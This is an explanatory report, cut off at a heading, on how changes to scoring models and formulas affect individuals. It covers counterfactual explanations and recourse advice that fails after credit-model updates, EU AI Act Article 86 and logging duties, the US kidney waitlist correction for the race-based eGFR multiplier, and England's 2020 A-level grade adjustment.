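$\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of factor $k$, the median distance between people's values and the median value. Suppose it is €8,000 for income and €1,000 for card debt, and a refused applicant would get the loan with either €4,000 more income or €1,500 less debt. Dividing each change by its MAD gives distances of 0.5 and 1.5, so the search returns the change in income. The calculation doesn't account for whether she would find it harder to get a pay rise than to reduce her debt.

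The choice of distance measure can change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their previous grades, entrance exam score and race. One Black student had a previous grade average of 2.4 and an exam score of 28.5, and the network predicted a result well below average. When they measured distance in raw units, the nearest record with an average prediction had a grade average of 4.8, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. When they adjusted for how much each factor varies, the nearest such record had a grade average of 2.6 and an exam score of 35.7. Both records also changed the student's race to white, which showed that the network relied on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

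The search changes the record but keeps the weights $w$ fixed, while a paired re-run puts the same record through both the old and new models. An applicant who needs €4,000 more income under the new model might have needed no extra income under the old one, or much more than €4,000.

### When the model and the person have both changed

Suppose a lender scored a customer at 640 last year and at 630 this year. In between, it replaced its model and her finances improved. The lender re-runs both models on both versions of her file:

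| | Last year's file | This year's file |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 640 | 660 |
| **New model** | 620 | 630 |

Her score fell by 10 points, from 640 to 630. The lender can divide the fall between the model and her data by applying one change at a time, but it has to choose which to apply first.

| Order | Effect of the model | Effect of her data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model first (640, 620, 630)** | −20 | +10 | −10 |
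| **Data first (640, 660, 630)** | −30 | +20 | −10 |

The order matters because the better finances add 20 points under the old model and only 10 under the new one. The 10-point difference comes from the two changes in combination, and it reduces the effect attributed to whichever change is counted second.

The average that Budhathoki and colleagues use is a Shapley value, taken over these two orders:

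$$\text{model} = \tfrac{1}{2}(620-640) + \tfrac{1}{2}(630-660) = -25,$$

$$\text{data} = \tfrac{1}{2}(660-640) + \tfrac{1}{2}(630-620) = +15.$$

The shares add up to −10. The method attributes half of the missing 10 points to the model and half to the data.

The equal split is a convention. Budhathoki and colleagues require the shares to add up to the total and a cause that did not change to get a share of zero, but either order in the table also meets both requirements. They average across orders because they see no reason to prefer one. That is reasonable, but sometimes there is a reason to prefer one. If the lender changed the model in January and the customer's finances improved in June, the historical order gives the model a share of −20. If she is disputing this year's decision, the relevant share is −30, calculated using this year's file.

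The average can even mislead a customer about what the old model would have decided. If the pass mark is 660, the old model would have approved this year's file, but the new model refuses it. A customer told only that the new model accounts for −25 points would add 25 to 630, get 655, and conclude that the old model would have refused her too.

The same method can give each factor in her file its own share. Budhathoki and colleagues report that the full calculation takes minutes for up to 30 factors.

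### Advice that stops working after an update

People can use a counterfactual explanation as advice. An applicant who learns that she needed €4,000 more income may spend a year getting it and then apply again. If the lender has updated its model by then, it may refuse her even though the old model would have approved her. A paired re-run of her first application would not show that the update changed her outcome, because both models refuse that application. To detect the change, the lender would have to re-run her second application.

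Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, were the first to try to measure how often this happens. They trained a model, generated advice for the people it turned down, and trained a second model of the same type on different data. They then measured how much of the advice failed under the second model. The results below are for advice generated with Wachter and colleagues' search method, and each range covers several types of model.

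| Data for the first model | Data for the second model | Advice that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Bail decisions, 1978 | Bail decisions, 1980 | 0.1% to 100% |
| School pupils in Jordan | School pupils in Kuwait | 30% to 100% |
| German credit records | A corrected version of the same records | 0% to 37% |

Accuracy did not predict these failures. On the bail data, both logistic regression models were at least 94% accurate, yet 98% of the advice failed. With gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, less than 1% of the advice failed. The school result deserves little weight, because the data included fewer than 130 pupils from each country and moving a model from Jordan to Kuwait is not how a school would update it. All the figures also assume that people follow the advice exactly.

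The search itself is largely to blame. It looks for the nearest record that the model approves, which usually lies just past the boundary between refusal and approval, so a small shift in the boundary can leave it on the wrong side. For a simple linear model whose boundary moves against applicants by a distance $\delta$, Rawal and colleagues derive a failure rate of

$$1 - e^{-\rho\delta},$$

where $1/\rho$ is the average distance by which the advice overshoots the old boundary. If the advice overshoots by one unit on average and the boundary moves by half a unit, 39% of the advice fails.

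Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, ran a more controlled test. They kept each piece of advice fixed and tried it on 200 altered versions of the model that produced it. The eight kinds of alteration included small random changes to the weights, retraining on a resampled dataset and a switch to a different network design. On a FICO dataset about home equity credit, the advice from Wachter and colleagues' search still worked only 52% of the time. Yet even the most disruptive kind of alteration, retraining on resampled data, changed only 4.9% of the models' ordinary predictions, averaged over four datasets. A lender could therefore truthfully report that an update left about 95% of decisions unchanged, even if the update had invalidated about half of the advice the lender had given out.

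Researchers have developed many methods for giving advice that still works after the model changes. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) introduced ROAR, which looks for advice that would still work under the worst model change within a set limit. RobX tests small variations of the advised record and, if the model's approval is unstable, moves the advice towards the record of a real person whose approval is stable. BetaRCE trains a set of alternative models and looks for a record that nearly all of them are likely to approve. APΔS tests the advice against small random changes to the model's weights. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) presents a newer method whose single setting for caution is the lowest average probability of approval it will accept across a group of models.

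Kostrzewa and Zięba got these results on the home equity data. The distance is the average change per factor, in units of how much the factor typically varies.

| Method | Advice that survived | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| ROAR | 92.7% | 0.477 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100.0% | 0.959 |

RobX's advice survived 100.0% of the time, but following it required more than twice as much change as following the original search's advice. ROAR otherwise did well, but 7% of its advice did not work even on the current model. On this dataset, APΔS did better than the original search on both survival and the amount of change required. On a breast cancer dataset, however, its advice survived 94% of small changes to the weights but only 11% of retrainings from a new random starting point. A lender that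 wants to promise lasting advice therefore has to know what kind of update it will make. The benchmark also doesn't consider whether a person could make the changes, or how long they would take.

The extra effort may fall unevenly across demographic groups. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) ran 7,020 experiments on 39 datasets in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*. Advice that more often stayed valid after a model update tended to come with larger gaps between groups in how much people had to change. The advice most likely to stay valid steers people towards records like those of many approved applicants, who mostly belong to the majority group. In hiring, for example, a self-taught programmer might be told to get a degree.

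They argue that the organisation should share the burden. Because of multiplicity, it can train several equally good replacement models and deploy the one under which the most past advice still works. If one person's advice would work under a randomly chosen replacement with probability $p$, the chance that it would work under at least one of $k$ replacements is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.5$ and $k = 5$, that is 97%. But the organisation can deploy only one model for everybody, and a model under which one applicant's advice works may invalidate the advice given to another. Ganesh and colleagues found that choosing among 10 or 100 models helped most where about half of the advice already worked, and hardly at all where nearly all of it failed.

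To choose a model this way, a lender has to store the advice it gave and test each candidate model against it. The lender would then know before launch whose advice the update would invalidate, and could warn those people or honour the old terms for a while.

### Article 86 of the AI Act and the duty to keep logs

The GDPR right applies only to decisions made solely by automated means, though the Court reads this broadly. *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog essay, recounts the Court's 2023 ruling that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role. Since 20 November 2026, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has also given borrowers the right to ask for an explanation and a human review if automated processing played any part in their creditworthiness assessment.

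Article 86 of the AI Act applies more widely, to decisions that a deployer takes based on output from a high-risk AI system. The Act's Annex III lists these systems, which include ones for recruitment and credit scoring. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 86, CK could have asked the deployer for an explanation instead of having to pursue the provider. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right. AlgoSoc concludes that it matters only when the GDPR gives a person no right to an explanation, for instance when an employee made the decision with the system's help.

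Article 26(6) of the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatically generated logs for at least six months, if the deployers control those logs. The logs may show when the system produced a result.

The log-keeping duty and Article 86 now have different start dates. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. For the systems in Annex III, it postponed most of the rules on high-risk AI from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The postponed rules are Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include the log-keeping duty. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and has applied since 2 August 2026, its original date.

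For now, though, Article 86 may have little to apply to, because the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* also exempts providers and deployers of high-risk systems that are on the market before the postponed rules start to apply, unless the systems' design changes significantly from that date. Read literally, this exempts every Annex III system in use today, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

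If a lender substantially redesigns an exempt older scoring system in 2028, the redesign may bring the system under the Act and give refused applicants a right to an explanation. But the lender could still leave the redesign out of the explanation, because Article 86 covers the system whose output the deployer used, and an earlier version had no role in the decision. The log-keeping duty does not require a deployer to keep the old model or run it again, and an applicant who asks after a year may also find that the deployer has deleted the logs.

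### Criticism of explanations that satisfy the law

In 2026, several researchers argued that technical explanations do not give people what the law entitles them to. According to SmarterArticles, a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most academic work meant to connect the law with explanation methods fails to do so. The legal scholar Łukasz Górski called technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Three researchers in Germany argued that the most popular explanation methods cannot, for mathematical reasons, show a person whether the decision about her was wrong.

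The judgment partly answers this. The Court wanted CK to understand how D&B had used her data so that she could contest the result, and it did not expect the explanation to prove an error. She can check her data for errors using her separate right to see it. Wachter and colleagues wanted to give people information they could use without understanding the model, such as that €4,000 more income would have got a borrower the loan. They did not set out to describe the model's inner workings.

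These replies work less well when the model is faulty. Suppose an update introduces an error like Equifax's, so that a lender's model reads every credit history as 15 months shorter than it is. The lender tells a refused applicant that it would have approved her if her credit history were 15 months longer. This is true of the faulty model, and it is the kind of explanation the Court suggested. She would probably wait 15 months and apply again. Telling her instead that the previous version would have approved the same application would not prove the new version wrong, but it would give her a reason to ask what had changed.

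## Kidney waiting times recalculated patient by patient

Since 2023, transplant hospitals in the United States have had to identify and notify their kidney patients who lost waiting time because of an old formula. The recalculation was easy because the formula has only a few inputs and anyone can run it on a calculator, but finding the old test results was much harder.

### The multiplier and the threshold of 20

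The glomerular filtration rate is how fast the kidneys filter blood. It is difficult to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that failing kidneys clear too slowly. A lower estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) means worse kidney function.

The first widely used equation, MDRD, dates from 1999 and raised every Black patient's eGFR by 21%. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, recount that its developers justified this by claiming that Black people have more muscle on average. A successor from 2009, CKD-EPI, used a multiplier of 1.159. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the 2009 equation is

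$$\text{eGFR} = 141 \times \left(\frac{\text{creatinine}}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}} \times 1.159\ \text{(if Black)}.$$

The multiplier mattered most near an eGFR of 20 because adults can start to gain waiting time at that level, and more waiting time gives them higher priority for a kidney. Howell (2023), in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, explains that an adult's waiting time starts when they register with an eGFR of 20 or less, when their eGFR falls to 20 after they register, or when they begin regular dialysis, whichever comes first.

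Without the race multiplier, a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.48 has an eGFR of 18.0, and his waiting time starts. If he is Black, the 2009 equation multiplies this by 1.159 and gives 20.9, so his waiting time doesn't start until his unadjusted eGFR falls to 17.3. If that drops by two points a year, he reaches the threshold about 16 months later than a white man with the same kidney function.

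In 2021, a task force of American kidney specialists and patients recommended removing race from the calculation. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the national waiting list, banned race-based formulas from 27 July 2022. The ban helped later patients but did not restore waiting time already lost, so OPTN's board addressed this in a second policy, which took effect on 5 January 2023. OPTN's original proposal, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, would only have encouraged hospitals to take part, but the final policy required them to.

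### What transplant programmes had to do

OPTN could not identify the affected patients from its own database. It had never recorded which formula a hospital used. It also collected eGFR values only if they were 20 or lower, as Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, notes, and the values that needed checking were above 20. The work therefore fell to the transplant programmes, which had until 3 January 2024 to complete these steps, according to OPTN's *For professionals*:

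1. Notify every kidney candidate, whatever their race, that the review was coming.
2. Search for old laboratory results for each Black candidate, in the programme's own records and by asking the patient and the referring kidney doctor.
3. Look for a date on which the patient's eGFR was over 20 with the race multiplier but would have been 20 or less without it.
4. Send OPTN the evidence and ask it to backdate the patient's waiting time to that date, even if the patient had not yet joined the list.
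5. Notify every candidate again, this time of whether they were eligible.
6. Confirm to OPTN that all this was done.

Laboratories had sometimes already done the paired re-run in step 3. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive (2026) that before 2021, laboratories typically printed two eGFR values on each report, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. A programme that found such a report could read both results from it. If a report gave only the race-based value, the programme could recalculate the eGFR.

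OPTN deliberately set a narrow standard of proof because it wanted to compensate only for delay that the formula had caused. Patients of any race can also join the list late because a doctor refers them late.

### What the letters told patients

The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance provides a sample first letter for candidates whom the hospital has recorded as Black. It tells the patient that she "may be eligible" for more waiting time, and that the hospital needs a laboratory report with her creatinine level and a race-based eGFR over 20. It also explains what eGFR is, why the threshold matters and how the multiplier could make a patient look healthier than she was. Patients who want to know whether their doctor used the multiplier have to ask, because OPTN does not have that information.

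The first letter went out before the search, so patients could not learn from it how the formula had affected them. One purpose of the letter was to let patients provide old test results that the hospital didn't have. OPTN also wanted patients to be able to correct their race in its records.

A later notice could be much more specific. ABC News' *New race-neutral kidney evaluation moves thousands of Black patients up transplant waitlist* describes one that a patient called Evans posted on TikTok in 2023. Her waiting time had originally started in April 2019, and the letter gave the earlier start date she would have had under the new calculation, a comparison that lenders don't give to borrowers they refuse.

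One patient sued Swedish, a hospital system in Washington state, alleging that it was slow to tell him he should move up the list. Swedish replied that it had acted "expeditiously" and that he had received a transplant, Mahoning Matters reported.

### Who got time back, and what it did for them

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a national study of the policy in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. According to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026), they found that 21,119 candidates received a median of 1.7 years of extra waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025. The total was 51,061 years, or a mean of 2.4 years, which is higher than the median because some people gained far more than 1.7 years. Howell found that among those whose time OPTN corrected in the first six months, a quarter gained 0.9 years or less and one person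 gained 16.4 years.

The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 each month. The rate among all other candidates didn't change significantly at the start, then fell at the same pace. Lyden, Miller and colleagues used registry data on 166,099 candidates and also found a rise among Black adults but not among others with similar characteristics (*Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*).

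Simple before-and-after figures are harder to interpret. Li compared people who registered in the year before the July 2022 ban with those who registered in the year after.

| Chance of a deceased-donor kidney within a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 23.7% | 26.9% |
| **White** | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| **Hispanic** | 23.0% | 23.9% |
| **Asian** | 18.0% | 21.3% |

Asian candidates gained about as much as Black candidates, although neither policy was meant to help Asian candidates. Something else must also have been raising transplant rates.

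Of the people who received extra time, 7,484 had a transplant during the study period, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Some of them would have had one anyway. A hospital can tell a patient exactly how much waiting time she lost under the old formula, but usually not whether she would have received a kidney sooner without that loss, because that also depends on which kidneys became available, who else was waiting and whether her doctors accepted the offers. The timing sometimes suggests that the extra time helped. Craig Merritt received a kidney in 2023, a few days after learning of a four-year credit, according to the American Kidney Fund's *Removing race from kidney tests increases Black patient transplants*.

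### Patients whose records were missing

Obayemi and colleagues followed the review at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois. Its staff searched the electronic records of 274 Black candidates by hand.

| Result of the review | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received waiting time | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory results found | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
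| Removed from the list | 26 |
| Died | 9 |

The 109 patients gained 298 years in total, with a mean of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7. Individual gains ranged from one month to 21 years.

Northwestern could not tell which of the 104 patients without qualifying results had lost waiting time. Obayemi and colleagues call all 274 patients eligible, but that number comes from a list of the centre's Black candidates, so some of the 104 may never have lost any time. Others probably did, but had their blood tested at an emergency department or a commercial laboratory whose results Northwestern could not see.

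Some patients had no early test results. People who first learn of their kidney disease when they need emergency dialysis may never have been tested when the multiplier would have mattered. Tests taken after dialysis began don't help, because waiting time already counts from the start of dialysis.

Obayemi and colleagues cite reports that some clinics and health systems erased race-based eGFR values. Doing so removes a misleading number from a patient's file, but it may also destroy her only proof that the number delayed her.

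Nationally, fewer than one in three Black candidates received extra time. Khazanchi told The Philadelphia Inquirer that late diagnosis might explain this, but so might differences in programmes' resources for searching old records. Two other single-centre studies found shares of 26% and 54%. That gap could come from differences in the hospitals' patients or in how thoroughly the hospitals searched, so it is risky to assume that the formula had no effect on a candidate who received no extra time. To be honest with one of the 104, the hospital would have to tell her that it found no record and that the formula may still have delayed her.

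The review also left out people who had died before it began and those whom no doctor had ever referred, because it covered only patients on the waiting list. For others, the credit came too late to help. According to a lawsuit that The Atlanta Journal-Constitution described, a man named Holt learned that he was due four years of credit, but three hospitals had already dropped him from their lists as his health declined.

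### Which formula would the hospital have used?

To show that the multiplier delayed a patient, a programme has to compare the old result with the one a race-free formula would have given. OPTN allowed any such formula. A programme could use the old equation and select "non-Black", or use an equation that researchers refitted without race and published in 2021. Obayemi and colleagues describe the 2021 equation as mandatory, but OPTN's instructions and Lyden and colleagues' account of the rules both contradict this.

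For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9, the 2021 equation is

$$\text{eGFR} = 142 \times \left(\frac{\text{creatinine}}{0.9}\right)^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{\text{age}}.$$

For patients near the threshold, the new equation tends to give a result between the old equation's two values. Here are the results for two Black men aged 60.

| Creatinine | 2009 equation with multiplier | 2009 equation without multiplier | 2021 equation |
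|---|---|---|---|
| **3.48** | 20.9 | 18.0 | 19.3 |
| **3.30** | 22.3 | 19.2 | 20.6 |

The first man lost time whichever race-free formula the programme uses. The second lost time under the 2009 equation without its multiplier, but not yet under the 2021 equation. He is the example in the sample letter, which gives his eGFR as 23.3 with the multiplier and 19.2 without it. (The ratio of the two is 1.21, the multiplier from the older MDRD equation, although the letter names CKD-EPI.) Patients reading the letter would conclude that a man like him was entitled to time, and under OPTN's rules he was. But a programme using the 2021 equation would have found that he didn't qualify on that date.

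The choice of comparison also affects how much time a patient gets back. A 60-year-old man's eGFR falls to 20 when his creatinine reaches 3.19 under the 2009 equation without the multiplier, 3.38 under the 2021 equation and 3.61 under the 2009 equation with the multiplier. If his creatinine rises by 0.2 a year, and ignoring the small effect of aging, the 2009 equation with the multiplier delays him by about 25 months compared with the same equation without it, and by about 14 months compared with the 2021 equation.

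Both answers are valid. Dropping the multiplier isolates the effect of race in the old formula, while the 2021 equation shows how a hospital using the current formula would have assessed him. OPTN let programmes use whichever formula gave the patient the earlier date. That is reasonable for a remedy, but a letter stating how much time someone lost should also name the formula used.

The 2021 equation can also disadvantage patients who are not Black. A white man of 60 with a creatinine level of 3.30 has an eGFR of 19.2 under the 2009 equation, which is low enough to start his waiting time. Under the 2021 equation his eGFR is 20.6, which is too high. If his hospital switched equations before he registered, the switch delayed the start of his waiting time. He would not learn this from OPTN's notices, which concern only the race multiplier.

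### The 2025 deadlines for telling patients

By 2024, OPTN had reason to think some programmes were not telling patients the results of their reviews. The policy required programmes to notify candidates of the review but did not explicitly require them to share each person's result (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*). In January 2025, OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee proposed making this an explicit requirement.

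The proposal would require programmes to tell every candidate whether they had found supporting records, whether they had asked OPTN for extra time and, if so, whether OPTN had granted it. This suits patients with missing records, because they would learn the result of the search without being led to think that the formula had not harmed them.

Another OPTN committee suggested a deadline of 30 days for this last notice. The Minority Affairs Committee settled on 10 business days, in line with OPTN's other notices to patients. Its plan to cover everyone who had registered since 4 January 2024 met more resistance. Several hospitals, and every OPTN committee that commented except the Patient Affairs Committee, objected that notifying people retrospectively would take staff away from other work. The Minority Affairs Committee kept the requirement, gave programmes a year to comply, and voted 10–0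 to send the proposal to the board.

The board approved it in June 2025. According to OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025), the rules took effect on 10 September 2025 and programmes had until 11 September 2026 to notify the earlier registrants. Programmes must also write down which sources they will search and record what they find for each patient. But the 10 days run from OPTN's reply to a request, and the policy sets no deadline for the search, so a slow programme can still leave a patient waiting for months.

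### The people who moved back

Crediting one person on a waiting list with extra time can move another person back. Suppose a white woman has waited four years and a Black man has waited three for the same type of kidney. A credit of 1.7 years takes him to 4.7 and puts him ahead of her. The correction may delay her transplant, even though her own waiting time hasn't changed and the old formula was never wrong about her kidney function. Results similarly depended on other people when England adjusted its A-level grades in 2020.

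The programmes told her about the policy, because the notices went to all candidates. They also had to tell her that she was not eligible for extra time. She could have worked out that other people might now pass her. But OPTN's rules do not require any notice to state that a patient has moved back, by how many places or for how long. OPTN did not include warning such patients among its reasons for writing to everyone.

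In a commentary on Khazanchi's study, the physician Ebony Boulware wrote that the findings suggest the policy "did not harm individuals of other races". The study supports only the weaker claim that the transplant rate for other candidates as a group did not fall significantly. The supply of kidneys was growing at the time. Li counted 49,296 transplants in the two years before the July 2022 ban and 54,621 in the two years after it. The number of white recipients rose from 20,998 to 21,843, even though their share fell from 42.6% to 40.0%. With more kidneys available, a patient who lost her place to someone with a credit could still have as good a chance of a transplant as before, but a worse chance than if nobody had passed her.

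To find out who missed out on a kidney or got one later, OPTN would have to replay the allocation of each kidney using the old waiting times. Each transplant that went to a different person would change the queue for the next kidney, and OPTN would have to guess whether doctors would have accepted offers they never received. The people who moved back include Black candidates who received no credit. If the old formula delayed one of the 104 patients at Northwestern but nobody could find her test results, she never got that time back and also fell behind patients whose hospitals had kept better records.

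## England's adjusted A-level grades of 2020

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus pandemic. These included A-levels, which pupils usually take at 18 and which universities use to choose their students. Grades run from A* down to E, and U means ungraded. Teachers supplied grades instead, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, designed a statistical rule for adjusting them. The rule was a form of post-processing, although it adjusted teachers' judgements rather than a model's outputs. Every pupil had a grade before and after the adjustment, so the exam boards knew whose grade had changed.

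### Ofqual's case for a rule

For each subject, schools submitted the grade each pupil would most likely have got in the exam and the pupil's rank among classmates. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the share of A* grades would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9% if the exam boards had awarded the teachers' grades unchanged. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their pupils would do on a good day, but some pupils have a bad day in a real exam.

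Ofqual was more worried about differences between schools. It had no time to train teachers to a common standard, so a pupil with strict teachers could have received a lower grade than an equally able pupil with generous ones. Research also suggested that teachers rank pupils more accurately than they predict grades. Ofqual therefore relied on the rankings and, in larger classes, ignored the grades.

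The education secretary had also directed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years, and Ofqual has a legal duty to keep standards steady. In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Ofqual (2025) compared a grade to a hurdle that should stay at the same height, so that employers don't have to ask whether an A was easier to get in some years than in others.

### How the rule worked

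The exam boards started with the grades that a school's pupils had got in the subject over the previous three years. They adjusted these if the current class had done better or worse than its predecessors in GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16. The predicted share of pupils at school $j$ with grade $k$ or better was

$$P_{kj} = c_{kj} + r_j\,(q_{kj} - p_{kj}).$$

Here $c_{kj}$ is the share of past pupils who got that grade or better, $q_{kj}$ is the share that national patterns would predict for the current class from its GCSE results, and $p_{kj}$ is the same prediction for the past classes. The weight $r_j$ is the proportion of pupils with usable GCSE records in the current class or the past ones, whichever is lower.

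In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7% of a school's past pupils got a B or better. GCSE results predicted that 43.7% of the current class and 38.3% of the past pupils would do so. With $r_j$ at 0.89, this difference raised the prediction for the current class from 42.7% to 47.5%. The school had 35 pupils in the subject, and the top 17 in the teachers' ranking provisionally got a B or better.

Small classes needed different treatment because a few past results are a poor guide to the next ones. Ofqual measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of current pupils and the number of past ones:

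$$H = \frac{2\,n_{\text{now}}\,n_{\text{past}}}{n_{\text{now}} + n_{\text{past}}}.$$

If $H$ was below 5, the boards used the teachers' grades. If it was 15 or more, they used only the statistical prediction. In between, they blended the two, giving the prediction more weight as $H$ rose.

### A class of ten

Suppose a class has ten pupils, and 30 pupils took the subject at the school in the previous three years. $H$ is 15, so the teachers' grades have no weight. Of the 30 past pupils, three got an A, 12 a B, 12 a C and three a D. The current class's GCSE results are similar to theirs, so the boards make no adjustment for them.

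| Rank | Pupil | Teachers' grade | Calculated grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amira | A | A |
| 2 | Ben | A | **B** |
| 3 | Chloe | A | **B** |
| 4–5 | Two others | B | B |
| 6–9 | Four others | C | C |
| 10 | One other | D | D |

The teachers proposed three As, but the school's history allows only one, so Ben and Chloe drop to a B. If the teachers had thought Ben very slightly better than Amira and ranked him first, he would get the A and she would get the B, even though the rule, the school's history and both pupils' work would be the same.

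Ben's grade also depends on other pupils' results. If three more of the 30 past pupils had got an A, the school's share would have been 20%, which allows two As, and Ben would have kept his A. The same would have happened if this year's GCSE results had raised the predicted share of As by ten percentage points. Ben's own GCSE results count towards that prediction, but he is only one of ten pupils.

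Class size matters too. With six pupils instead of ten, $H$ would be 10 and the boards would weight the teachers' grades and the prediction equally. The teachers' three As would be 50% of the class, compared with the 10% predicted. The average is 30%, or about two of the six pupils, so Ben would again have kept his A.

Finally, the boards converted each pupil's rank into a notional mark, with 100 marks to a grade, and set national grade boundaries to match a national prediction for the subject. In Ben's class, the B band runs from 10% to 50% of the way down the ranking. Ben is 15% of the way down (the middle of the second tenth), so he is seven-eighths of the way up the band and his mark is 487.5. An A provisionally requires 500. If the national boundary for an A were 480, he would get an A because of results at other schools.

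Ofqual knew that one pupil could displace another. Some people feared that schools would protect their own pupils by giving low ranks to private candidates, who often use a school only to sit their exams. Ofqual therefore had the exam boards calculate everyone else's grades first and then fit the private candidates in. It couldn't separate ordinary classmates in this way, because the rule worked by comparing them with each other.

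### Whose grades changed

The boards issued the calculated grades on 13 August 2020. The rule had changed 41.3% of the teachers' A-level grades, as Tes (2020) reported. It lowered 39.1% and raised about 2.2%.

| Share of A-level grades | 2019 exams | Teachers' grades | Calculated grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A\*** | 7.7% | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| **A or better** | 25.2% | 37.7% | 27.6% |
| **B or better** | 51.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |

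The calculated grades were slightly better than those of 2019, so Ofqual could truthfully announce that results had risen. But a pupil would more naturally compare her calculated grade with her teachers' grade.

In December, Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) matched the teachers' and calculated grades for all 718,276 A-level entries and counted the changes by pupil and by type of school. Of the 274,566 pupils, 29.9% had no grade changed, 55.0% had some changed and 15.1% had all of them changed. (The accompanying text swaps the first and last of these figures, but Ofqual's other totals fit only this version.) About two-thirds of pupils had at least one grade lowered.

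In practice, the rule's effects varied by type of school. The small-class figures below are the share of entries in classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades.

| Type of school | Grades lowered | Entries in small classes | A or better, 2019 | A or better, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | 33.8% | 8.3% | 43.3% | 48.7% |
| **Comprehensive** | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.5% | 22.1% |
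| **Further education college** | 45.6% | 5.9% | 12.3% | 13.7% |
| **Sixth-form college** | 39.8% | 0.6% | 21.9% | 22.0% |

Fee-charging independent schools gained far more top grades than sixth-form colleges, and small classes were a major reason, but not the only one. Further education colleges had many more small classes than sixth-form colleges, yet the rule lowered more of their grades. Ofqual pointed out that the figures also depend on how generous each school's teachers had been.

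Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) compared adjustments across socio-economic groups and found them similar in size overall. At A* and A, the gap between teachers' grades and calculated grades was larger for better-off pupils, while at lower grades it was larger for poorer pupils. Ofqual found no evidence of systematic bias against disadvantaged groups. This finding is compatible with the differences between schools, and it could not reassure an individual pupil about her own grade.

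### The search for pupils the rule had wronged

A lowered grade was not necessarily wrong, because exams often produce lower grades than teachers expect. Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* (2020) cites an earlier study of five A-level subjects in which 31% of pupils whose teachers estimated an A got a lower grade. But those pupils, unlike the 2020 pupils, had sat exams, and their papers accounted for the difference.

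Before results day, Ofqual tried to find pupils for whom the rule was unreliable, particularly brilliant pupils at schools that rarely produced top grades. It looked for pupils whose GCSE results, or whose teachers' grades, were far above those of their classmates. It then narrowed these to pupils who ranked first or second in the class and whose grade the rule had changed. Each method flagged less than half a percent of entries, and the two initial lists had little overlap. Exceptional GCSE results were a poor indicator that the rule was unreliable, since the calculated grade matched the teachers' grade for 64% of the pupils with such results, compared with 59% of all entries.

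Individual cases were often just as unclear. One pupil ranked first out of 25, and the rule cut her A* to an A. Her school's grades averaged only 0.12 of a grade above the calculated ones, so Ofqual thought she might have been treated unfairly. Another pupil ranked first out of 37 and fell from an A* to a C, but the school's grades averaged 1.19 grades above the calculated ones. Ofqual thought some reduction was appropriate but couldn't tell how much.

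If a gifted pupil's A* became an A, no one could tell from the available data whether her teachers had been right or a little too hopeful, because she had not sat the exam. Ofqual decided not to correct any grades in advance and to leave these cases to appeals.

Tests on the 2019 results could not settle them either. Ofqual had compared 11 versions of the rule, and in 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested, the chosen version put more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result. This is reasonable evidence that the rule worked for groups, though the figures exclude schools with fewer than ten pupils in the subject. But "within one grade" counts a B as accurate for a pupil who would have got an A, and most of the downgrades were by exactly one grade.

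### What pupils could learn and appeal

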